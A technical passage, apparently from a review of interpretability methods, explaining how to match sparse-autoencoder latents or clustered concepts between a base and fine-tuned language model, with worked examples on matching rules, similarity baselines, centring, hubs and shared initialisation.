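| B1 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| B2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

B1 and F1 are very probably the same concept. Pairing them would force B2 and F2 into a pair at 0.05, for a total of 1.00. The best bijection swaps the partners instead, for a total of $0.68 + 0.60 = 1.28$. The algorithm has correctly maximised the total, but a preserved concept now has a matched cosine of 0.68.

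### Similarity thresholds

The simplest remedy is to accept a pair only if its cosine reaches a threshold. A common choice for SAEs is 0.7. EleutherAI chose it by matching two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. The average cosine was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the others. Requiring a cosine above 0.7 for both vectors excluded over 99% of the latents on which the matchings disagreed.

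That argument makes sense for those SAEs, but it doesn't justify using 0.7 as a general standard. A threshold of 0.7 would probably be too low for K-means concepts extracted from a single word, which often have high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated.

The order of thresholding and matching also affects the result. In the two-by-two example, running the Hungarian algorithm first and then removing pairs below 0.7 leaves nothing, because the two chosen pairs have cosines of 0.68 and 0.60. Removing the low cosines first leaves only B1–F1, the correct match.

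*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* applies the threshold first. It treats two SAE directions as possible partners if their cosine is at least 0.7, then counts matches in two ways:

- A maximum matching is a one-to-one matching with as many pairs as possible.
- An exclusive matching keeps a pair only if neither member has any other possible partner.

In the three-by-three example, the possible pairs are B1–F1, B1–F2 and B2–F1. The maximum matching contains two pairs, B1–F2 and B2–F1. The exclusive matching contains none, because every possible pair includes a concept that also appears in another possible pair.

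The two counts can therefore differ greatly, but they hardly differed in the paper's data. The paper compared SAEs with 16,384 latents that had been trained on different collections of text. The activations came from embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Depending on the collections and the model, the maximum matching covered 26% to 59% of the directions and the exclusive matching covered 25% to 57%. The small gap suggests that few directions had several possible partners above 0.7. A large gap would suggest that many of the pairs are ambiguous.

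### Mutual nearest neighbours

Two concepts are mutual nearest neighbours if each is the other's closest match. In the three-by-three example, B1 and F1 are the only such pair. F3's closest match is B3, but B3's closest match is F2, and F2's is B1.

Finding these pairs requires only the largest entry in each row and column, so it is practical even for very large SAEs. Unless there are ties, no concept can appear in two pairs, and concepts without a mutual closest match stay unpaired. A threshold is still useful, because two concepts can be each other's closest match at a cosine of 0.3 if all other candidates are even less similar.

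However, the rule misses good matches. B2 has no mutual nearest neighbour, even though its cosine with F1 is 0.91, because B1's cosine with F1 is 0.01 higher. Counting B2 as lost would be a mistake. A concept that fails this test should be checked against its ordinary nearest neighbour. If their cosine is low, the concept may be gone, but if it is high, the concept failed only because another concept is closer to that neighbour.

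If there are no ties, greedy matching keeps every mutual nearest-neighbour pair, because no other pair containing either member has a higher cosine. The best bijection can separate such a pair, as it does with B1 and F1, the only mutual nearest neighbours in the three-by-three example.

### Dummy partners

Another remedy is to let the Hungarian algorithm leave concepts unmatched for a fixed penalty $d$. Each base concept and each fine-tuned concept gets its own dummy partner, and pairing a concept with its dummy incurs this penalty. Unused dummies can pair with each other without penalty. The algorithm then finds the optimal matching as usual, and any concept paired with a dummy counts as unmatched.

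The price $d$ is not the threshold for accepting a pair. Leaving a base concept and a fine-tuned concept unmatched requires two dummies, one for each, so the algorithm prefers to pair them whenever

$$c_{ij} < 2d$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of the pair. If the cost is $1 - S_{ij}$ and the lowest acceptable cosine is 0.70, then $d$ should be 0.15. Setting it to 0.30 would allow cosines down to 0.40.

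With $d = 0.15$, the best solution for the three-by-three example keeps B1–F2 and B2–F1 and leaves B3 and F3 unmatched. Its total is $0.10 + 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.49$, compared with 0.79 for the full bijection. The same setting also fixes the two-by-two example by keeping B1–F1 and leaving the other two concepts unmatched.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* uses dummy partners to compare stages in the training of Tulu 3. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example answers. The next, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to favour the better of two answers. A score for the overall similarity of the models' concepts dropped from layer 14 to layer 15, and the paper used the matching to look for the cause.

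The concepts in this study are clusters of tokens with similar activations, and another language model labels them. At layer 14, the matches between the SFT and DPO models mostly make sense. "Month names" is paired with "Month names", for example, and "Last names" with "Surnames and Names". Layer 15 has more unmatched concepts on both sides and some strange pairs, such as "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". The paper concludes that the concepts themselves change between these layers after DPO.

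The paper describes the dummy cost of 0.0025 as the threshold for accepting a match, but its examples include accepted pairs with costs of up to 0.0049. This is probably because both sides have dummies, which would double the real limit to 0.0050. All the listed pairs fall just within that limit.

There is a more serious problem with the cost itself, which doesn't use cosines. For two concepts $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it is

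$$c_{\alpha\beta} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \Big|\,|P_{i\alpha} - P_{j\alpha}| - |Q_{i\beta} - Q_{j\beta}|\,\Big|$$

Here $P_{i\alpha}$ is how strongly token $i$ belongs to concept $\alpha$ in one model, $Q_{i\beta}$ is the same for concept $\beta$ in the other, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If every token either belongs to a concept fully or not at all, then for large $N$ the formula simplifies to

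$$c_{\alpha\beta} \approx \delta(1 - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the share of tokens that belong to exactly one of the two concepts. This makes rare concepts very easy to match. Among 100,000 tokens, take two concepts with 100 tokens each and none in common. Then $\delta$ is 0.002, and the cost is about 0.0020, which is low enough to accept. Now take two concepts with 2,000 tokens each that share 1,700. Then $\delta$ is 0.006, and the cost is about 0.0060, which is too high.

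The study's memberships are graded, so these numbers are only a guide, but they may explain why the pair "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols" had one of the lowest costs at layer 15, while two concepts both called "definite article" at layer 14 only just qualified. The strange pairs are therefore weak evidence that DPO changed the concepts. Dividing the number of shared tokens by the number that belong to at least one of the two concepts would treat rare and common concepts more fairly. This gives 0% for the first pair above and 74% for the second.

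### Soft matching with optimal transport

All the one-to-one rules assume that a concept has at most one counterpart. If fine-tuning splits a concept into two narrower ones, these rules can pair the original with only one of them, and the other looks new or gets an unrelated partner. Soft matching lets a concept divide its weight among several partners.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, do this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move a set of weights from one place to another. Each latent in the first dictionary has a weight $a_i$ and each in the second has a weight $b_j$. Both sets add up to 1. The plan $P_{ij}$ says how much weight goes from latent $i$ to latent $j$, and it solves

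$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, ab^\top) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

The first term is the cost of the plan, where $c_{ij}$ is low for similar latents. The second penalises departures from an even spread, in which each latent divides its weight among all the latents in the other model in proportion to their weights. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore spreads the weight more widely.

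Even when fractional matches are allowed, the best bijection is still an optimal plan if the dictionaries have the same size, all the weights are equal and $\varepsilon$ is zero. Soft matching becomes useful when the weights differ or $\varepsilon$ is positive. Suvorikova and colleagues weight each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation, so latents that are often strongly active count for more.

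Suppose the weights in the three-by-three example are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the base concepts and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the fine-tuned concepts. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the best plan is:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

B1 sends 60% of its weight to F1 and 40% to F2, while F1 receives half its weight from B1 and half from B2. This describes the overlap better than any one-to-one matching could. However, B3 still sends all its weight to F3 at a cosine of 0.40, because all of a latent's weight must be assigned, so soft matching needs a threshold too. Suvorikova and colleagues define one by measuring the share of a latent's weight that goes to sufficiently similar partners. With a minimum cosine of 0.70, that share is 100% for B1 and B2 and zero for B3.

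An example from their experiments, which compared SAEs trained with different random seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, shows why the direction matters. Two latents in different SAEs were both most active on words such as "mom" and "dad". On documents about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. The second latent accounted for almost all of the first's activity but also had other counterparts. The researchers point out that such fractions don't prove that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

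Comparing an SAE with itself is a good way to check the choice of $\varepsilon$. Every latent is then its own perfect partner, so it should keep all of its weight. In the TinyStories experiments, latents kept 99.8% of the weight at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, but only 69% at 0.30 and 21% at 0.60. At the higher settings, the penalty causes much of the apparent splitting of weight between partners. Suvorikova and colleagues used 0.10 when they looked at individual latents.

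### Choosing a rule

The rules disagree because they answer different questions:

| Question | Rule | Answer in the three-by-three example |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything in the fine-tuned model resemble this base concept? | Nearest neighbour in each row | B1 and B2 have close matches; B3 doesn't |
| Does anything in the base model resemble this fine-tuned concept? | Nearest neighbour in each column | F1 and F2 have close matches; F3 doesn't |
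| How similar are the dictionaries if each concept counts only once? | Best bijection | Mean cosine of 0.74 |
| How many concepts can have a close partner of their own? | Threshold, then maximum matching | Two of three |
| Which pairs are each other's closest match? | Mutual nearest neighbours, with a threshold | B1–F1 |
| Which concepts are left without an acceptable partner? | Bijection with dummy partners | B3 and F3 |
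| How is a concept divided among its counterparts? | Soft matching | B1: 60% to F1, 40% to F2 |

A good way to find out what fine-tuning did to individual concepts is to start with nearest neighbours in both directions, then resolve the collisions using a bijection with dummy partners. A full bijection is better for an overall score or for an experiment in which every concept needs a partner.

The matching rule may matter less than what is being compared. Suvorikova and colleagues scored the same TinyStories SAEs, which have 64 latents each, using both decoder vectors and activation patterns. For decoder vectors, the mean cosine was 0.435 with nearest neighbours and 0.408 with the Hungarian algorithm, and only 1.1% of latents, less than one per SAE, had a match of 0.7 or higher. For activation patterns, the mean similarity was about 0.63 with nearest neighbours and 0.57 with the Hungarian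 algorithm, and 29% to 31% of latents reached 0.7. The two kinds of similarity aren't quite on the same scale, since the one for activations cannot be negative. Still, a figure such as "30% of the latents match" is hard to interpret without the matching rule, the threshold and the kind of similarity used.

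## What similarity to expect when nothing has changed

A matched cosine is hard to interpret without two reference values. The ceiling is the score between concepts extracted in two separate runs on the same unchanged model, and the floor is the score between unrelated concepts. A mean matched cosine of 0.55 suggests large changes if the ceiling is 0.95, but almost none if the ceiling is 0.57. If the floor is 0.53, the same score suggests hardly any similarity.

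Both values depend on the extraction method, the layer and the number of concepts, so they have to come from the same set-up as the comparison.

### The ceiling: extracting twice from one model

To find the ceiling, researchers repeat the extraction on the base model and match the two base dictionaries by the same rule as in the real comparison. The repeat should vary everything that differs between the base and fine-tuned extractions, except the model's weights. That usually means changing the random seed that sets the starting weights for an SAE, or the starting centres for K-means. PCA gives the same components every time it is run on the same inputs, so its ceiling has to come from different samples of inputs.

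Paulo and Belrose measured how much the seed matters for SAEs. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feed-forward network in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and changed only the seed. Both were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero.

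In the EleutherAI study behind the 0.7 threshold, a latent counted as shared if Hungarian matching gave it the same partner for both the encoder and decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3.1 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. No fine-tuning was involved in either case, but in a comparison between a base and a fine-tuned model, a reader could easily take such numbers as evidence that fine-tuning had replaced most of the concepts.

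The matching rule explains little of this. When Paulo and Belrose used nearest neighbours instead of the Hungarian algorithm, the shared fraction hardly changed. The mean cosine was only slightly higher, because most latents had the same cosine under both rules. The exceptions were mainly latents whose nearest neighbour the Hungarian algorithm had matched to another latent.

Suppose a comparison finds close partners in the fine-tuned model for 38% of 10,000 base latents, leaving 6,200 without one. If the ceiling is 42%, about 5,800 would have had no partner even without fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't show which latents make up the excess of 400, and the excess may not be real, since the shared fraction also varies from one pair of seeds to the next. An unmatched concept is therefore weak evidence of change unless it reappears in repeated extractions from the base model.

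### Latents that reappear and latents that don't

Training SAEs with more seeds helps identify the latents that reappear. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, making nine in total, and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

This is much more than the $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, we would expect if every latent had the same 58% chance of having no counterpart in each SAE. Some latents must therefore be much more reproducible than others. The most frequently active latents tended to have counterparts in all eight SAEs and the rarest in none, although there were many exceptions.

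A more careful way to compare the models is to train several SAEs on the base model and look for fine-tuned partners only for the latents that recur across them. One base SAE should be left out of this selection and used to measure how often the selected latents match again. Some of them will have matched only by chance, so even without fine-tuning they wouldn't all match again. The selection also leaves out many rare concepts, which may be the ones a specialised fine-tuning changes most.

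Latents that don't reappear can still have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each latent, then tested whether it could use the explanation to predict which texts activated that latent. One latent in the first SAE was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions based on its explanation were right 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer, often non-English words. If the second SAE had come from a fine-tuned model, this mismatch would have looked like fine-tuning had removed a legal concept.

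The type of SAE also affects the ceiling. In GPT-2, SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of such ReLU SAEs reported that more than 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries, which also tend to be more reproducible. Longer training increased the overlap, and allowing more latents to be active at once reduced it. In Pythia-160M, the overlap was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. A ceiling from one layer or type of SAE therefore shouldn't be used for another.

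### Does more data make the concepts reproducible?

More data helps, but it may not be enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and matched each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, they found:

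| Training activations | ReLU: same partner in both matchings | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner in both matchings | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a whole batch of tokens instead of on each token.

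The shared fraction was still rising at 50 million activations, even though reconstruction quality was already close to that of the reference SAE in many settings. Two SAEs can therefore both reconstruct activations well without finding the same concepts. The table doesn't give the ceiling for 500 million activations, which would require a second SAE trained on that many.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data ends up with the same dictionary as one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows. There are four conditions:

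1. Both SAEs have the same design and training objective.
2. The samples become large enough to represent the full distribution of activations.
3. Training gets close to the best possible solution.
4. Only one dictionary is best, apart from the order of its latents.

More data directly helps with the second condition. In the seed study, SAEs trained on the same data found different dictionaries, which suggests that the third or fourth condition often fails. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop.

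The differences may be smaller than the individual cosines suggest. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that latents that vary with the seed lie in low-dimensional subspaces that are themselves reproducible. Two SAEs can cover the same subspace with different vectors. In four dimensions, for example, one could use the four coordinate axes and the other these four vectors:

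$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Both sets span the whole space, but no cosine between them is higher than 0.5, so none of the eight vectors would count as shared.

### The floor: random dictionaries

Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 768$, the width of Pythia-160M, that is 0.036. The floor for a matched cosine is higher, because matching picks the largest of many cosines. For a nearest-neighbour search among $K$ random directions, the average best cosine is at most

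$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln K}{d}}$$

The formula gives these limits:

| Dimensions $d$ | Concepts $K$ | Highest expected average |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 512 | 0.31 |
| 768 | 2,048 | 0.14 |
| 768 | 32,768 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 |

Matching two random dictionaries gives a more exact value and takes little effort. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) did this for SAEs with 512 latents, trained on a 128-unit layer of small neural networks that solve physics equations. The mean matched cosine was 0.255 for random dictionaries and 0.265 to 0.270 for SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network.

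The ceiling was therefore only about 0.01 above the floor. Decoder cosines would be almost useless for comparing two versions of such a network, since even replacing all the concepts could hardly lower the score. Latents from different seeds had similar activation patterns, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between each latent and its best match. Those correlations should be compared with their own floor, because smooth patterns in a small network are likely to resemble one another anyway.

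Random directions are a weak baseline if the real concept vectors are concentrated in one part of the space. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) used a stricter baseline of random vectors with the same mean and variance as the real dictionary. The paper compared SAEs each trained on one image model with an SAE trained on three models together. Depending on the model, 23% to 38% of the real concepts had a cosine above 0.5 with their match, compared with none of the random vectors. Copying the full covariance would be stricter still, because it also preserves how the coordinates vary together.

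### The floor: shuffled pairs

Another way to get a floor is to keep the real vectors and shuffle the pairs. If every base concept gets a random fine-tuned partner, the expected mean cosine is the average over all possible pairs. For the table with "street", "red" and "crowd" in the section on nearest neighbours, this average is 0.81, just below the best match for "red" at 0.84.

This floor accounts for similarity shared by all the concepts, but not for choosing the best match. A real matched cosine is the largest of $K$ values, so it would usually exceed the average of a shuffled table even if no concept had a true counterpart. A better baseline is each base concept's highest cosine with another concept in its own dictionary. If "red" has a cosine of 0.86 with "street" in the base model, a cross-version match at 0.84 doesn't show that "red" is still present after fine-tuning.

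Shuffling can also make the test too easy by destroying structure that unrelated concepts would have. Patil and colleagues rejected a test that shuffled the values of a physical quantity across positions, because every smooth quantity passed it. They instead compared their results with those from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. Shuffling the coordinates within each concept vector would be the equivalent mistake here, because it would remove the common component along with the concept.

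Any further analysis of the matched pairs also needs its own baseline. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, matched latents from different stages of an SAE's training by their activation patterns, then checked whether partners were similarly specific to one part of speech, such as nouns. Near the start of training, when the latents had no stable identity, the correlation between partners' specificity was already about 0.30. Matching had paired latents with similar activation patterns, and specificity was measured from those same patterns. When Yang instead compared each latent with itself over time, without matching, the correlation at that stage was 0.03.

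With both reference values, a mean matched cosine $s$ can be put on a common scale:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

For example, a score of 0.50 with a floor of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.55 has an adjusted value of 0.875. This adjusted value is less useful for a single concept, whose own ceiling may be very different from the average, and it becomes unstable when the ceiling and floor are close.

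### A mean that all activations share

A simple formula gives the effect of a large component that all the concepts share. Write two unrelated concepts as $u = m + s_1$ and $v = m + s_2$. The vector $m$ is the part they share, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the specific parts. Assume that $m$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are at right angles to one another and that the specific parts have the same length $\|s\|$. Three of the four terms in the dot product are then zero:

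$$u \cdot v = m \cdot m + m \cdot s_2 + s_1 \cdot m + s_1 \cdot s_2 = \|m\|^2$$

Each vector has a squared length of $\|m\|^2 + \|s\|^2$, so

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|s\|^2}$$

If the shared part is twice as long as the specific parts, the cosine is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$, even though the concepts have nothing else in common.

Now let the specific parts have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other. The numerator becomes $\|m\|^2 + \rho\|s\|^2$, which gives:

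| Length of shared part ÷ length of specific part | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the whole difference between an unrelated concept and an identical one is only 0.04.

If $c_0$ is the cosine of unrelated concepts, the formula can be rearranged to estimate how similar the specific parts are:

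$$\rho = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

With $c_0 = 0.78$, the match for "street" at 0.95 corresponds to a specific cosine of 0.77, and the match for "red" at 0.84 corresponds to a specific cosine of only 0.27. These estimates are rough because they assume that both versions have the same shared part and that their specific parts are equally long.

K-means averages activations, so differences between individual images partly cancel and the part shared by a single word's activations becomes even more dominant.

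Suppose each activation consists of a part of length 10 shared by all concepts, a part of length 3 for its own concept, such as "dog", and a part of length 10 particular to the image, all at right angles. Two activations from different concepts have a cosine of $100/209 = 0.48$. Averaging 100 activations from one concept into a centroid shrinks the image-specific part to a length of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$. The centroids of two concepts then have a cosine of $100/110 = 0.91$, although the concepts are no more alike than before.

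Khayatan and colleagues found cosines of 0.90 to 0.99 after shifting their concepts, and these values therefore need a baseline too. A natural baseline is the cosine between each shifted concept and the other 19 fine-tuned concepts. If those cosines are also around 0.90, much of the apparent recovery comes from the word rather than the concept.

SAE decoder vectors are less affected by the mean activation, because the SAE adds the fixed vector $b$ to every reconstruction. That vector can represent the mean, so the latents don't have to.

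### Centring

Centring means subtracting the mean activation before computing the cosines. With K-means, subtracting the mean from each centroid after clustering gives the same result as centring the activations first, because shifting every activation by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them. Other methods, such as Semi-NMF, can find different concepts if the activations are centred first.

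Researchers can subtract each version's own mean from its activations, or subtract the base model's mean from both. The first option removes any change that fine-tuning made equally to all activations, leaving only changes in how the concepts differ from one another. The second keeps that shared change. A report should state which mean it used, since the two options can give very different cosines for the same concepts.

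After centring, the cosine of unrelated concepts should be close to 0. It is usually slightly below, because the centred vectors have to balance out. If $K$ specific parts are equally long and at right angles, subtracting their average leaves every pair with a cosine of

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For 20 concepts, that is about −0.05. The floor and ceiling should both come from centred vectors as well.

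Centring can also make a stable concept look unstable. The vectors $(10, 0.1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 0.1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but after subtracting the shared 10 it drops to 0. When a centroid is this close to the mean, centring leaves almost nothing, and a small change in which images belong to the cluster can turn the remaining vector in any direction. Reporting the length of each centred vector makes such cases easy to recognise.

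Centring also does not remove a direction along which the activations vary strongly. Yang found that in layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the variance along the strongest direction was about 380 times the average over all directions. Since the layer has 768 dimensions, this direction accounts for about half of the total variance. Two concepts that lie far out on the same side along such a direction can still have a high cosine after centring. Removing the strongest direction from both versions shows how much the result depends on it. This works better as an extra check than as a standard step, because the direction may carry part of a real concept.

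### Hubs

Some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of an unusually large number of others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović showed in *Hubs in Space* (2010) that the number of times each point appears among the nearest neighbours of others tends to become very uneven as the number of dimensions grows. Points near the mean of the data are more likely to be hubs, because they are relatively close to everything.

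In concept matching, the centroid of a large, varied cluster can be a hub and falsely suggest a merger. One way to check for hubs is to count how many base concepts are matched to each fine-tuned concept. With 20 concepts on each side and each base concept matched at random, there is only about a 5% chance that any fine-tuned concept gets five or more matches. A count that high can come from a hub or from a real merger. Repeating the count between two extractions from the base model helps distinguish them, since hubs should appear there too.

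Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) corrects for hubs. Conneau, Lample and colleagues introduced it in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018) to match word vectors between languages. For a base concept $u_i$ and a fine-tuned concept $u'_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(u_i, u'_j) = 2\cos(u_i, u'_j) - r(u_i) - r(u'_j)$$

Here $r(u_i)$ is the average cosine between $u_i$ and its $n$ nearest neighbours in the fine-tuned dictionary, and $r(u'_j)$ is the same for $u'_j$ in the base dictionary. A hub has a high $r$, which lowers its scores.

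In this invented example, H is a hub:

| | F1 | F2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| B2 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| B3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

All three base concepts have H as their nearest neighbour. With $n = 2$, the average $r$ is $(0.82 + 0.81)/2 = 0.815$ for H, $(0.80 + 0.35)/2 = 0.575$ for F1, and 0.81 for B1. The CSLS score is therefore $1.64 - 0.81 - 0.815 = 0.015$ for B1 and H, and $1.60 - 0.81 - 0.575 = 0.215$ for B1 and F1. B1 is now matched to F1 and, by the same calculation, B2 is matched to F2. B3 stays matched to H because it has no other close candidate.

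CSLS doesn't change which full one-to-one matching is best, because its correction subtracts one number from each row and one from each column. The Hungarian algorithm relies on the same fact. CSLS can change the result of a nearest-neighbour search, greedy matching or any rule with a threshold. CSLS scores aren't cosines, so a comparison that uses them to choose partners should still report the cosine of each chosen pair. Centring often reduces the problem too, because it removes the shared component that makes a vector near the mean similar to all the others.

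### A shared starting point

Two SAEs can also have similar decoder vectors because they started from the same random weights. Yang trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and matched its decoder vectors at the start of training with those at the end. The mean cosine was 0.895, an angle of about 26 degrees. The activation patterns changed much more, with a mean matched cosine of only 0.13, so by the end the latents were active on quite different tokens.

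Yang gives two explanations for the high cosine. The first is that training changes the decoder vectors only slightly, partly because it regularly rescales them to length 1. The second is that any two random dictionaries of this size can be paired almost perfectly, since they have far more vectors than dimensions. This can't be right, because the formula for random dictionaries gives an average cosine of at most 0.14 for 2,048 vectors in 768 dimensions. The high cosine must come mainly from the starting vectors.

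Now suppose that one SAE is trained on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, both from the same start. Let $w$ be the starting vector of a latent, and let each final vector have a cosine of $c$ with it. If training moved the two vectors in unrelated directions $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

$$v = c\,w + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\,e_1, \qquad v' = c\,w + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\,e_2, \qquad \cos(v, v') = c^2$$

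For $c = 0.895$, the cosine is 0.80, so the pair would pass a threshold of 0.7 even though the SAEs had learned nothing in common.

Other SAEs may move much further from their starting points. In Paulo and Belrose's study, 42% of latents reached a cosine of 0.7 with a partner that started from different weights, which would be very unlikely if most vectors had stayed as close to their starting points as Yang's did. Comparing an SAE's saved starting weights with its final ones is the simplest way to find out how far it moved.

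Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's large public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between neighbouring layers of these models, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results of that matching probably depend on the shared seed.

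When two SAEs start from the same weights, matched latents can have the same number in both. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so if the SAEs start from different seeds, only about one matched pair in the whole dictionary should share a number by chance. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs from their ReLU SAEs, and in two of them both latents have the same number (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 latents in each SAE, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the SAEs probably had the same starting weights.

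The first of these pairs had a mean cosine below 0.2. In the SAE trained on 5 million activations, the latent was active on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner in the reference SAE was active on mathematical formatting and code. The two may have been matched because both still retained part of their shared starting vector. Ghosh and colleagues report that the encoder and decoder matchings agree for 67% to 85% of latents in Gemma-2-2B, and interpret this as a sign that latents have recognisable counterparts before their directions align closely. But a shared initialisation could produce much of that agreement even if the matched latents represent different concepts. It may also have raised the fractions of shared latents, so these are not directly comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for different seeds.

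Training both versions' SAEs from the same starting weights is still useful because it removes one source of random differences between the dictionaries. The floor then has to include the effect of this shared start. One way to measure that effect is to apply a random rotation to the fine-tuned model's activations and train another SAE on them from the same starting weights. The rotation preserves all lengths and angles among the activations, but their concept directions no longer correspond to those of the base model. If the matched cosine is still well above that of random dictionaries, the excess comes from the shared start.

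## How the number of concepts changes the result

Increasing the number of concepts in a dictionary, $K$, gives each base concept more candidates, which raises the matched cosine by chance alone. This effect is small and easy to calculate. A larger $K$ also changes the concepts themselves, because a larger dictionary can divide a subject more finely. This can affect the matched cosine much more than chance does, and it can make the choice of partner arbitrary.

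### The best cosine by chance

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the exact distribution of the cosine between two random directions. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 768$, over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations (0.108) of zero.

Call the cosines of one concept with $K$ random candidates $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and the largest one $M$. For any positive number $t$,

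$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \le \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t c_j}\big] \le K e^{t^2/2d}$$

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the sum includes the largest term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \ln K / t + t/2d$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2d \ln K}$, which gives the limit used for random dictionaries:

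$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln K}{d}}$$

The true average is slightly lower:

| Concepts $K$ | Dimensions $d$ | Limit | Approximate true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,096 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 32,768 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The limit grows very slowly with $K$. Doubling it requires raising $K$ to the fourth power, for example from 20 to 160,000. The highest cosine anywhere in the $K \times K$ table is the largest of $K^2$ values, so its limit is $\sqrt{2}$ times as high, or 0.11 for the second row. Evenly spread directions therefore cannot match at 0.7 by chance in a model of this size.

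### Why real activations give higher values

Real activations are not spread evenly over all the dimensions, partly because they lie mostly in a smaller part of the space. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examined the vectors that single layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream, and found that they cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between vectors from neighbouring layers on different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.033 in about 940 dimensions. Using $d = 940$ in the formula doubles the limits in the first two rows, to 0.08 and 0.16.

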